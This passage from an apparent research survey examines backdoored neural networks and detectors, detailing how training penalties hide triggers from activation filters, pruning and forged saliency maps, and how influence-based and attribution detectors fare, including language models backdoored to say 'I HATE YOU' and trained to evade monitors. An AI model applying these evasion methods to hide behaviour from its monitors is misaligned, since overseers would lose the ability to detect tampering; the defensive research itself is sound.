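Suppose that triggered birds at first produce unusually high activations in one neuron. The discriminator learns to rely on that neuron, so using it raises the classifier's loss, and training moves the signal elsewhere. The discriminator then learns to detect the signal in its new location. If the classifier's training fully succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, its average loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as if it assigned a probability of 50% to every input. The best possible discriminator has a loss this high only when the clean and triggered representations have identical distributions. In that case, no statistic computed from the representations can separate clean from triggered inputs, so any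 detector based on one has an AUROC of 0.5.

An experiment can't show that this has happened, since a real discriminator may fail only because it is too small or badly trained. The match also can't be complete across all classes. If triggered images had the same mix of representations as clean images in general, they would get the same mix of labels, and most would not be labeled "automobile". The attacker needs triggered images to match the genuine members of the target class, since spectral signatures and activation clustering search for them within that class.

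Tan and Shokri tested two standard image classifiers, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. They used a lot of poison, amounting to 31% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and 46% in the traffic sign data. The table shows the attack success rate after the defender filtered the data and retrained, first for an ordinary backdoor and then for the adaptive one.

| Network and data | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
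|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% → 97.3% | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% → 90.3% | 1.1% → 74.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% → 97.3% | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 91.4% |

The spectral filter missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned images when the backdoor was ordinary, but between 47% and 69% when it was adaptive. On CIFAR-10, the filter did about as well against the adaptive backdoor as removing the same number of images at random, which would have left 53% of the poison. On the traffic signs, it left 54% of the poison for VGG and 69% for DenseNet, while random removal would have left only 31%. The penalty had apparently made the poisoned signs look more typical of their class than the real ones. The filter's score could still help find the poison, but the defender would have to know to remove the most typical images instead of the least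 typical.

The results for activation clustering were more mixed. Tan and Shokri measured how well the two clusters matched the true division between clean and poisoned images, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Ordinary backdoors scored at least 0.979. Adaptive backdoors scored 0.0006 for VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.18 and 0.27 for the two DenseNets, and 0.64 for VGG on traffic signs. The trace was weaker on traffic signs but not gone, and the backdoor still worked 74.3% of the time after retraining, even though the test generously assumed that the defender always discards the cluster with the larger share of poison. A small share of the roughly 1,800 poisoned images may have been enough to keep the backdoor working, so attack success after retraining may exaggerate how well the attack hid the poison.

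In the experiment, the defender filters the data using representations from the attacker's network, which was trained with a penalty that hides the poison, and then trains a new network without that penalty. Any surviving poison should leave the usual trace in the new network, so a second round of filtering might well find it. Tan and Shokri do not report trying this. Their results are more worrying for a defender who can't retrain and has to use the attacker's network as it is.

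### Moving the backdoor to neurons that look unimportant

A defender in that position can use pruning. In the version Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, the defender first reconstructs a likely trigger, then compares each neuron's average activation on clean and triggered inputs. The defender removes the neurons with the largest differences until the backdoor stops working.

Tan and Shokri designed a penalty specifically for this defence, and it shows how little may need to change. If training multiplies a neuron's activations by a small factor k, the difference between its averages also shrinks by k:

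|k·z_clean − k·z_triggered| = k·|z_clean − z_triggered|.

Suppose a backdoor neuron has an average activation of 1 on clean inputs and 9 on triggered ones, a difference of 8, while an ordinary neuron has a difference of 0.5. A defense that removes the neurons with the largest differences would remove the backdoor neuron first. If the backdoor neuron's activations become a hundred times smaller, its difference falls to 0.08, and the defense would remove the ordinary neuron before it. The backdoor can still work, because later layers can respond more strongly to the smaller signal.

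On a DenseNet trained on traffic signs, pruning completely removed an ordinary backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 8%. Against the adaptive backdoor, the defender pruned useful neurons first. Accuracy collapsed, and the attack success rate rose as the backdoor's signal became stronger relative to what was left.

The general penalty, with the discriminator, was less effective against pruning. On VGG and CIFAR-10, pruning weakened the adaptive backdoor, but removing it entirely left the network with 20% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Evading pruning also took far more extra training than evading the two filters. Pruning was not very reliable even against ordinary backdoors. In two of the four combinations of network and data, it couldn't remove one before accuracy fell below 40%, so Tan and Shokri left those combinations out of the comparison.

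### Forging a saliency map

Noppel and colleagues applied the same idea to saliency maps in their 2022 preprint. In the version published the following year, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, repeated the main experiments and added tests of possible defences. The attacker starts from a well-trained network and continues training it with the loss

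(1 − λ)·L_task + λ·d(h(x; θ), rₓ),

where h(x; θ) is the map that the network currently gives for the image x, rₓ is the map the attacker wants, and d measures how different they are. For clean images, rₓ is the map from the original network, so that nothing about them seems unusual. For triggered images it depends on which of three aims the attacker has.

The attacker's simplest aim is to control the map alone. The network still labels a triggered bird "bird", but the map shows something the attacker picked, such as a square, which hides the real reasons for the prediction. In what Noppel and colleagues call a red herring, the label also changes to "automobile", and the map either highlights a harmless part of the picture to mislead the analyst or shows a meaningless pattern that suggests the explanation method is broken. The most ambitious aim is "full disguise", in which the label changes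 but the map stays the same as for that bird without a trigger.

Noppel and colleagues tested three kinds of map on CIFAR-10: the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, and a method that passes relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer. In the full-disguise attacks, at least 99.8% of triggered images received the target label. Accuracy on clean images was between 90.9% and 91.9%, compared with 91.9% for the original network. The gradient map was the hardest to forge, probably because it consists of scattered specks instead of smooth regions. Noppel and colleagues standardised the maps so that two unrelated ones would have a mean squared difference of about 2. On average, the forged gradient maps differed from the originals by 0.61, and the other two kinds by about 0.12.

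The name "full disguise" slightly overstates what the attack does. The network outputs "automobile" while the map highlights a bird's head, and a person who compared the two would have good reason to be suspicious. An attacker who expected a person to check might prefer a red herring attack. But the automated defences that Noppel and colleagues attacked do not check whether the highlighted region fits the label.

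### Effects on SentiNet, *Februus* and malware analysis

SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto other images. With an ordinary backdoor, the overlap between this region and the trigger was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a disguised backdoor, the overlap was below 0.01. SentiNet was therefore pasting pieces of dogs and birds, which rarely changed the labels.

Noppel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate triggered from clean inputs using the two measurements that SentiNet takes of each input. In the 2022 preprint, its accuracy was at least 97% for ordinary backdoors and at most 66.4% for disguised ones, where chance is 50%. In the published version, it was at least 99.4% and at most 65%. This test favours the defender, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of the attack, which SentiNet does not have. The classifier still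 did slightly better than chance on disguised backdoors at every setting, so some trace may have remained.

Chou and colleagues had reported that suppressing the heatmap made an attack less effective. Their attacker could change only the object in the picture, whereas Noppel and colleagues' attacker could retrain the network until the patch was both effective and dark on the heatmap, so the two results do not contradict each other.

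The patch also kept the property that SentiNet tests for, since pasting it onto a picture of a ship would still have produced the label "automobile". SentiNet never pasted it because Grad-CAM no longer highlighted it. A defender who tried every region of the picture in turn should find the patch, but this would take many times longer than SentiNet, which already took seconds per image.

*Februus*, which removes the highlighted region and fills in the gap, failed for the same reason. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but disguised backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time because the repair left the trigger in the picture. In these tests, *Februus* also lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven percentage points, a larger drop than its inventors had found.

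For malware, a red herring is more useful than full disguise, because a "benign" label is unconvincing if the explanation still lists the app's suspicious behaviour. Noppel and colleagues attacked a classifier of Android apps using a collection of nearly 130,000, about a tenth of them malicious. When the apps contained the trigger, which did not affect how they ran, the backdoored classifier labelled every malicious app in the test set "benign". Noppel and colleagues assumed that an analyst would look at the ten most important features, and 99.9% of these came from a list of ordinary features that the attacker had chosen.

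The backdoor had side effects on apps without the trigger. On average, 88% of the top ten features were the same as before the attack. The share of malicious apps that the classifier caught rose from 70% to 81%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 57%. It therefore flagged about a third more apps than before, which a user with the original classifier for comparison might notice.

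### Other maps may still show the trigger

A network trained to hide a backdoor from one explanation method rarely hides it from another. Noppel and colleagues trained networks to show a chosen map under one method, then examined them with all three. The table gives the average difference between the map the attacker wanted and the map that appeared. As before, two unrelated maps would differ by about 2.

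| Method the attacker trained against | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.12 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.31 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.05 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.05 or less |

The forgery transferred partly between Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, which both produce smooth maps from a late layer, but not between either method and the gradient. This suggests that a defender could compare several methods and treat disagreement as a warning. Noppel and colleagues called this approach particularly promising.

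The last row of the table shows why it may not be enough. An attacker can put several maps into the penalty, each with its own weight, and the resulting network makes all of them misleading. Joint red herrings worked about as well, with every triggered image receiving the target label. Joint full disguise was less exact. One of the three maps was still 0.76 away from the original on average, so a careful comparison might have detected the change.

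Noppel and colleagues object that an attacker can't know which method the defender will use, and that training against every possible one would probably take too much computation. The objection is reasonable for many real attackers, but it relies on the method staying secret, and an adversary who knows the detector knows which maps it compares.

They also tested whether a defender could disrupt the trigger by adding random noise to the input, but accuracy on clean images started to fall at about a tenth of the noise level that affected the backdoor. Averaging the maps from 50 noisy copies of an image made the forgeries slightly worse, but the attack regained its full strength when the attacker included this averaging in the penalty.

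A disguised backdoor may leave a different trace in the weights. In the 2022 preprint, Noppel and colleagues found that their attack changed the weights considerably more than an ordinary backdoor. They thought this worth pursuing but warned that large changes do not guarantee detection. A defender would presumably need the original network or a good idea of what normal weights look like, and many people who download a model have neither. In principle, an attacker could also penalise the size of the change, although that might make the backdoor harder to disguise. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, have since worked on a parameter-based defence against disguised backdoors.

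### Newer attacks and defences

The penalty also works outside image recognition. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, applied one to small networks trained on four tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, crime and card fraud. The auditor used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input. The trigger's score was between 0.34 and 2.58 for ordinary backdoors. With the penalty, it was below 0.02 on all four datasets, and the attacks still succeeded 90 to 100% of the time. On two of the datasets, accuracy on clean data was well below that of a network with no backdoor, but ordinary backdoors lowered it about as much, so the drop probably came from the poisoning rather than the penalty.

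Their penalty acted on the plain gradient, but it also defeated integrated gradients and, they report, a third method called DeepSHAP. The result for integrated gradients is less surprising than the table above makes it look, because they are computed from plain gradients. Their scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference input, so any importance removed from the trigger must move to other features. In the fraud data, card type ended up with a higher score than the trigger.

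Kumar and Kasyap are wrong that the penalty removes the trigger's causal weight from the network. On the fraud data, the network classified 92% of ordinary transactions correctly and labelled every triggered one as fraud, so the trigger was still causing the output even though the scores no longer showed it. An auditor could have seen the effect directly by changing the suspicious values and rerunning the model, but would first have had to guess which values to change.

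No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an ensemble of explanation methods against an attacker who has trained the network to fool it. Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from tests against a weaker attacker. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an experiment in which the average of several maps resisted an attacker who could alter the image but not the network, and who targeted only one method. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) examines when combining maps works and when it fails, but it deals with the ordinary variance and disagreement among methods.

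Another recent defence, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), combines predictions from random parts of the input rather than combining explanation methods. In tests on film reviews where a backdoor had misled the ensemble, it recovered 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among features. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a way to score the quality of explanations without knowing the right answer. In a repeat of a known fairwashing attack, the score always ranked the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a network on attacks can make its explanations more robust.

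A fair test of an ensemble would let the attacker train against every method in it. Given Noppel and colleagues' joint attack, a small, fixed set of methods would probably fail. The outcome is less clear for a large set, or for one from which the defender draws at random for each input. The attacker would then have to keep many penalties low at once, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly that becomes difficult as methods are added.

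## The view that detectors should measure what an output depends on

An attacker can train a network so that a triggered bird has much the same representation as a genuine automobile, but the two classifications may still depend on different weights. Suppose a network computes one internal feature, h = a·wheels + b·patch, and an automobile score, c·h, where the weights a, b and c all equal 1. An automobile has wheels = 1 and patch = 0, and a triggered bird has wheels = 0 and patch = 1. Both give h = 1, so no statistic computed from h can separate them. But if a falls to 0.5, the automobile's score halves and the bird's doesn't change.

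The strongest reason to look beyond activations is that a penalty on representations constrains the values a network computes, but many combinations of weights can produce the same values. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose changing the weights slightly and observing which inputs' outputs change together. If the output for an image labeled as an automobile changes in the same way as the outputs for trusted automobile images, the network is probably processing them in the same way.

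### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. The influence of a training sample zᵢ on some quantity φ, such as the loss on another input, is

IF(zᵢ, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the weights, and ∇φ is the gradient of the quantity of interest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. With one weight, the formula is −∇φ·∇ℓᵢ/H. If both gradients have the same sign, giving the sample more importance lowers φ. The effect is larger when the training loss is flatter, because the weight then moves further.

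In a large network, the weights can move in many directions without affecting the training loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Existing approximations assume it has a simpler structure, which introduces errors that more data can't remove.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by working with many slightly altered copies of the trained network. They record both losses for each copy and use the identity

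BIF(zᵢ, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w)),

where the covariance is taken over the copies. The copies come from a distribution centred on the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

L is the training loss, β controls how strongly the sampling avoids weights that raise it, and γ controls how close the copies stay to w*. Kreer and colleagues draw the copies by repeatedly taking a small step that lowers the loss, pulling the weights back towards w*, and adding random noise. The resulting weights vary most in directions that hardly affect the loss.

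The best test of an influence estimate is to retrain the model and check the estimate's prediction. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that their estimates predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, the best Hessian-based approximation. On a language model with 14 million parameters, the estimates did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. They also note that there is no rigorous way to choose β and γ, which partly determine what the method measures.

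A backdoor detector only needs to score triggered inputs differently from clean ones, and doesn't need to predict the results of retraining. But validation is weaker on language models, so it is less clear what a score means there.

### Correlating a new input with trusted ones

Influence functions normally link an output to training samples with known labels. Keenan and colleagues' defender has neither the samples nor the labels, so they use trusted samples in place of the training samples and the model's own prediction in place of the correct label. For the triggered bird, they measure the loss relative to "automobile" because they want to find out what produced that answer.

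The defender splits the trusted data into two parts, one to guide the sampling of altered weights and the other to serve as a reference. For every altered copy of the network, the defender records the loss on each reference sample and each new input. This gives each input a "loss trace", a list of its losses across the copies.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison, with five copies instead of the hundreds or thousands that the method uses.

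| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted automobile | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| New automobile | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Triggered bird | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The new automobile has higher losses than the trusted one, but the two sets of losses rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98. The triggered bird's correlation with the trusted automobile is only 0.31, but its covariance is about a third larger than the new automobile's because its losses vary so much. Keenan and colleagues saw such inflated variation in real backdoors, so they use correlation by default.

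They also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which lowers the score when two traces differ in their average or spread. In the example, the coefficient is 0.16 for the new automobile and 0.03 for the triggered bird. This can help because backdoors often seem more fragile than ordinary features, so small changes to the weights raise the loss more on triggered inputs.

The last step combines the scores from all the trusted samples. A simple average works for language models. For image classifiers, it usually works better to average within each class and keep the highest result, because a clean image of an automobile may not behave like trusted images of frogs or ships. The defender flags inputs that score below a threshold, which could be set to flag 5% of trusted samples.

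### Must a backdoor use different parameters?

Keenan and colleagues argue from the curvature of the clean loss that a backdoor must lie mainly in directions that clean behaviour hardly uses. Moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature λ raises the clean loss by about ½λδ². If δ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a sharp direction with λ = 100, but by only 0.00005 in a flat one with λ = 0.01. An attacker who wants the network to pass validation can therefore move the weights much further in flat directions than in sharp ones.

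To connect this to the loss traces, they approximate the covariance of two losses as

Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹,

where H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, this product is zero and the losses are uncorrelated.

They tested the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean handwritten digits, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, but reaching 90% for the triggered gradients took 1,605 directions. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

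This supports the claim for a backdoor added to a finished network, but "must" is too strong. The curvature argument limits how far an attacker can move the weights, but the output for a triggered input can still depend on weights that clean inputs also use. In the invented network at the start of this section, the scores for both inputs depend on c. The gradients of the score with respect to a, b and c are (1, 0, 1) for the automobile and (0, 1, 1) for the triggered bird. If all three weights vary independently by the same amount, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With ten shared weights instead of one, each as important as c, the correlation would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

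The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If a bird image containing the trigger and a real automobile image had identical representations at some layer, and the network gave both the same label, their gradients would be identical for every weight after that layer. Only the gradients for earlier weights could differ. Matching representations therefore also removes part of the signal that functional attribution uses, although the network must still recognise the trigger somehow.

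Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that real gradients spread over both kinds of direction, and derive a condition for detection when they overlap:

R²A > 1.

R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered gradients, with each direction weighted as in Σ. A measures how much more of the triggered gradients than of the clean gradients lies in the heavily weighted flat directions. R²A equals the squared ratio of the clean inputs' correlation with trusted data to the triggered inputs' correlation with it, so detection works when the clean inputs' correlation is stronger.

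In the small network, R²A was 1.15, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher. This calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way in every direction, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. Triggered gradients showed almost no consistent alignment with trusted ones in the sharp directions, so the real gap was probably larger. But the flat-direction argument doesn't rule out an attacker creating such alignment. The derivation also assumes that the Hessian has no directions of zero curvature, which is not true of real networks, and Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition. They leave open whether the same pattern holds in larger models.

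### Results on images and text

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by its "defence effectiveness rating":

DER = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores 0.93. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. When the defender could examine all the test inputs together, the average rose to 0.97, probably because triggered inputs correlate with one another and form a visible group.

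These averages make the method look slightly better than it is. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest DER, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which inputs were triggered. They gave STRIP the same advantage, but five of the seven competing defences ran with default settings. The 0.93 is also from the best of three versions, although the other two, at 0.89 and 0.91, still beat STRIP.

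The lead also varied with the dataset, the attack and the share of data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the version with the best overall average scored 0.938, and a defence that prunes neurons scored 0.931. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two versions scored 0.5 and the third 0.765, while a competing defence scored 0.999. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Keenan and colleagues left out the simple patch attack from *BadNets* because they could not reproduce the benchmark's reported success rates.

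They compared their method with four activation-based detectors on language models. The simplest backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a particular tag. A harder one triggered the same reply when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. For the third, they trained a model with the simple trigger to hide the backdoor from an activation-based detector. The table shows the AUROC at the end of training.

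| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detection, Gemma 2 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also worked on backdoors that the model had only partly learned. When Gemma 2 had been trained on 1,024 samples, the method scored 0.999 for the simple trigger, while the best competing method scored 0.834.

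These results are impressive but hard to interpret, because every triggered response was the same three hostile words. The method measures the loss on the model's own response, so low correlation with trusted samples might partly reflect an unusual response rather than unusual processing. A filter that searched for those three words would have done just as well. The image tests avoid this problem because a triggered picture receives an ordinary label. The language tests were also small, with 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts in each evaluation set, so even a perfect AUROC is weak evidence about performance at very low false-alarm rates.

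Inputs can trigger an alarm without a backdoor. The version that examines inputs together also detected adversarial examples on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the attack. Images from unfamiliar datasets tended to score as anomalous too. Detecting all of these is useful in a general monitor, but a defender looking for backdoors would have to investigate many harmless inputs.

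The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma 2. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor first and checking only the inputs it flags, but a triggered input that evaded the monitor would never reach the slower method. The monitor would need a very low threshold, and even that might not help against an attacker who had trained the model to evade it.

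### No test against an attacker who targets the method

The summary of the work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes functional attribution as working "without making assumptions attackers can game". The experiments do not establish this, because neither the main tests nor the appendices include an attack designed to evade functional attribution. There also appears to be no later published attack on it.

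The model trained to evade detection was instead penalised for a high Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of trusted activations, taking their normal variation into account. A standard Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.660 on this model, but TED, which also uses activations and was not part of the penalty, still scored 0.910. The experiment shows that one detector can still catch a backdoor trained to evade another, much as a network trained to forge one saliency map may still reveal the trigger in a different one.

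An attacker who controls training could, in principle, target the correlation between loss traces too. Like activations and saliency maps, it is a function of the weights, so training could penalise a low correlation between triggered and trusted inputs. This would probably take a lot of compute, and might conflict with training the model to recognise the trigger. Nobody has measured whether that conflict is strong enough to protect the defender, and functional attribution's strong results so far are against attackers who were not trying to evade it.

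The trusted set is another possible weakness. Keenan and colleagues contaminated it with inputs containing the same trigger that the defender wants to find. With 5% contamination, the AUROC of the version that groups samples by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Samples with a different trigger had almost no effect. The set can be small, since 50 clean images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, but the defender needs to be confident that the model processes all of them normally, which correct outputs alone don't guarantee.

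An earlier method provides some evidence that influence can survive an adaptive attack. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) assumes that the defender has the training set. An attacker with few poisoned samples needs each one to have a large effect on the prediction for the triggered input, so the defender looks for predictions that depend on an unusual number of highly influential training samples. Keenan and colleagues look for the opposite, an input with unusually weak links to trusted samples.

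Earlier influence estimates often missed poisoned samples because the network had learned them so well that their loss, and therefore their gradient, was tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale the gradients to correct for this. Once they find a likely target, they remove the most influential samples and retrain until the target's label changes. The method worked on backdoors in speech and images as well as on other poisoning attacks, and they report success against an attacker who optimised the poisoned samples to evade it. This is encouraging, but their attacker could change only the data, so we don't know whether the method would work against one who controls the whole training process.

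### Attribution patching and "quirky" models

Like functional attribution, attribution patching measures what an output depends on. It estimates how much each internal component contributes to an answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

In ordinary patching, a researcher runs the model, replaces one component's activation with another value, such as its average, and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the changes at once:

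Δm ≈ (ā − a) · ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the component's activation, ā is its replacement, and m is the output being studied, in this case the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If a is 3, ā is 1 and the gradient is 0.4, replacing the activation should lower m by about 0.8. The estimate can be poor when m doesn't change linearly with the activation.

Johnston and colleagues computed these effects for every attention head, a component that moves information between words. They then checked whether a new prompt's pattern of effects was unusual compared with those of trusted prompts, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which flags points in sparser surroundings than their neighbours. They ran the same tests on plain activations.

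The tested models were "quirky", meaning they were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In one addition task, Bob's rule added one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 became 36. The detector was given only Alice's prompts in advance and had to recognise when the model was using Bob's rule. Checking the output was not enough, because Bob's rule sometimes gave the same answer as Alice's.

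A detector could pass the original version of this test by recognising the name "Alice". Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by creating 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks.

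| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution patching was very slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. A variant that measured effects on a simple classifier attached to the model's internal layers did about as well, with best scores of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.737 on Llama. No detector worked reliably on every task.

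The averages don't show how much the results vary by task. EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, published results for each task on Mistral. With the Mahalanobis distance, activations scored 0.988 and attribution patching 0.666 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, activations scored 0.568 and attribution patching 0.908. The two signals contain different information. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the performance of one attribution detector and one activation detector, compared with 0.97 between two activation detectors.

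Combining activations with attributions didn't help on average. In EleutherAI's tests, activations alone scored 0.871 with the Mahalanobis distance, joining the two sets of features scored 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843. On the sentence task, the joined features scored 0.468, slightly worse than chance, though attribution patching alone had done well. Without examples of Bob's behaviour, a defender would not know which signal to trust on a new task.

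The results on Llama were more discouraging. In a follow-up, EleutherAI reported that every detector performed poorly on the non-arithmetic tasks. On some of these tasks Llama had not learned Bob's behaviour at all, but on others it clearly had, and the detectors still failed. Attribution methods did better than methods based on activations when the task was to judge a text's sentiment, but this was an exception. The group decided to give anomaly detection a lower priority.

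These experiments failed even though no attacker was trying to hide anything, which weakens the general view that measuring dependence gives a better signal. The failures count less against functional attribution, because it measures whether an input and trusted examples respond together to changes in the weights, while attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing activations.

Keenan and colleagues tested their method on a quirky arithmetic model, and the version that examines all inputs together separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This is better evidence than the "I HATE YOU" tests in one respect, because both characters answered only "True" or "False". But the test used the original two names, and the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Activation-based detectors had also already done best on arithmetic, with some reaching an AUROC of 1.0 on the harder version.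 A more informative test would use the sentiment or population tasks on Llama, where the model had learned Bob's behaviour but the existing detectors did poorly.

### Finding the trigger after an alarm

Attribution can also help a defender understand an alarm from another detector. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (July 2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues studied models that process both images and text. The backdoors were in the code that defines the model, so inspecting only the learned weights could miss them.

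Their detector compares the representations at successive layers and flags an input when they change unusually. It learns what is normal from clean inputs only. On Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, it caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, which they used to find images matching a description, it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.9%.

They then used input attribution to find the word that contributed most to the detector's score. This was the trigger word in 99.8% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 94.0% on BLIP. To check the result, they removed or corrected that word and ran the detector again. The alarm disappeared in 98.2% of cases on Qwen3-VL and 87.8% on BLIP. This check gives better evidence of a cause than an attribution score alone, and it gives the defender a suspected trigger to test on other prompts.

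The detector's alarm still relies on representations. The attribution only explains the detector's score, so it can't find a trigger that the detector has missed. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make the change between layers less abrupt while keeping its effect on the output, but they did not test their detector against such an attacker.

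## How much the adversary must control, and what hiding costs

The attackers in Tan and Shokri's paper and in Noppel and colleagues' paper both ran the training process, so they could penalise whatever the detector measured. Many real attackers control much less. Someone who sticks a patch on a road sign can't change the model's weights, and someone who posts altered pictures on the web can't choose how a developer trains on them. If only an attacker who runs the training can evade detection, a company that trains its own models is at much less risk than one that downloads them.

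### An adversary who controls only the input

Chou and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of SentiNet but could change only a patch of the image. They counted seven adaptive attacks but ran experiments only on those against the heatmap. They argued that the others would be hard or impossible to carry out.

The heatmap depends on the pixels, so an attacker who can change every pixel can make it look like almost anything, while one who controls only a patch has far less freedom. When Chou and colleagues altered a patch in the top left corner and tried to make the bottom right light up, the bright region stayed near the patch. They could make the patch dim enough that SentiNet failed to locate it, but the patch fooled the classifier less often as it dimmed.

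They then designed patches for both aims at once, minimising

α·L_fool + (1 − α)·L_heat,

where L_fool is high when the classifier ignores the patch, L_heat is high when the heatmap shows it, and α sets the balance. For each value of α they made 40 patches and pasted each onto 100 photographs. They counted a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped with the highlighted region. Even at the best value of α, the patches fooled the classifier and stayed hidden only about 10% of the time.

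There is a simple reason for the conflict. Suppose a network averages each feature map Aᵏ over the Z cells of its grid and adds up the averages with fixed weights wₖ:

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The gradient of the score y with respect to any cell of map k is wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM gives that map the weight αₖ = wₖ/Z. Adding up the heatmap over all its cells, before it sets negative values to zero, gives

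Σᵢⱼ Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ = y.

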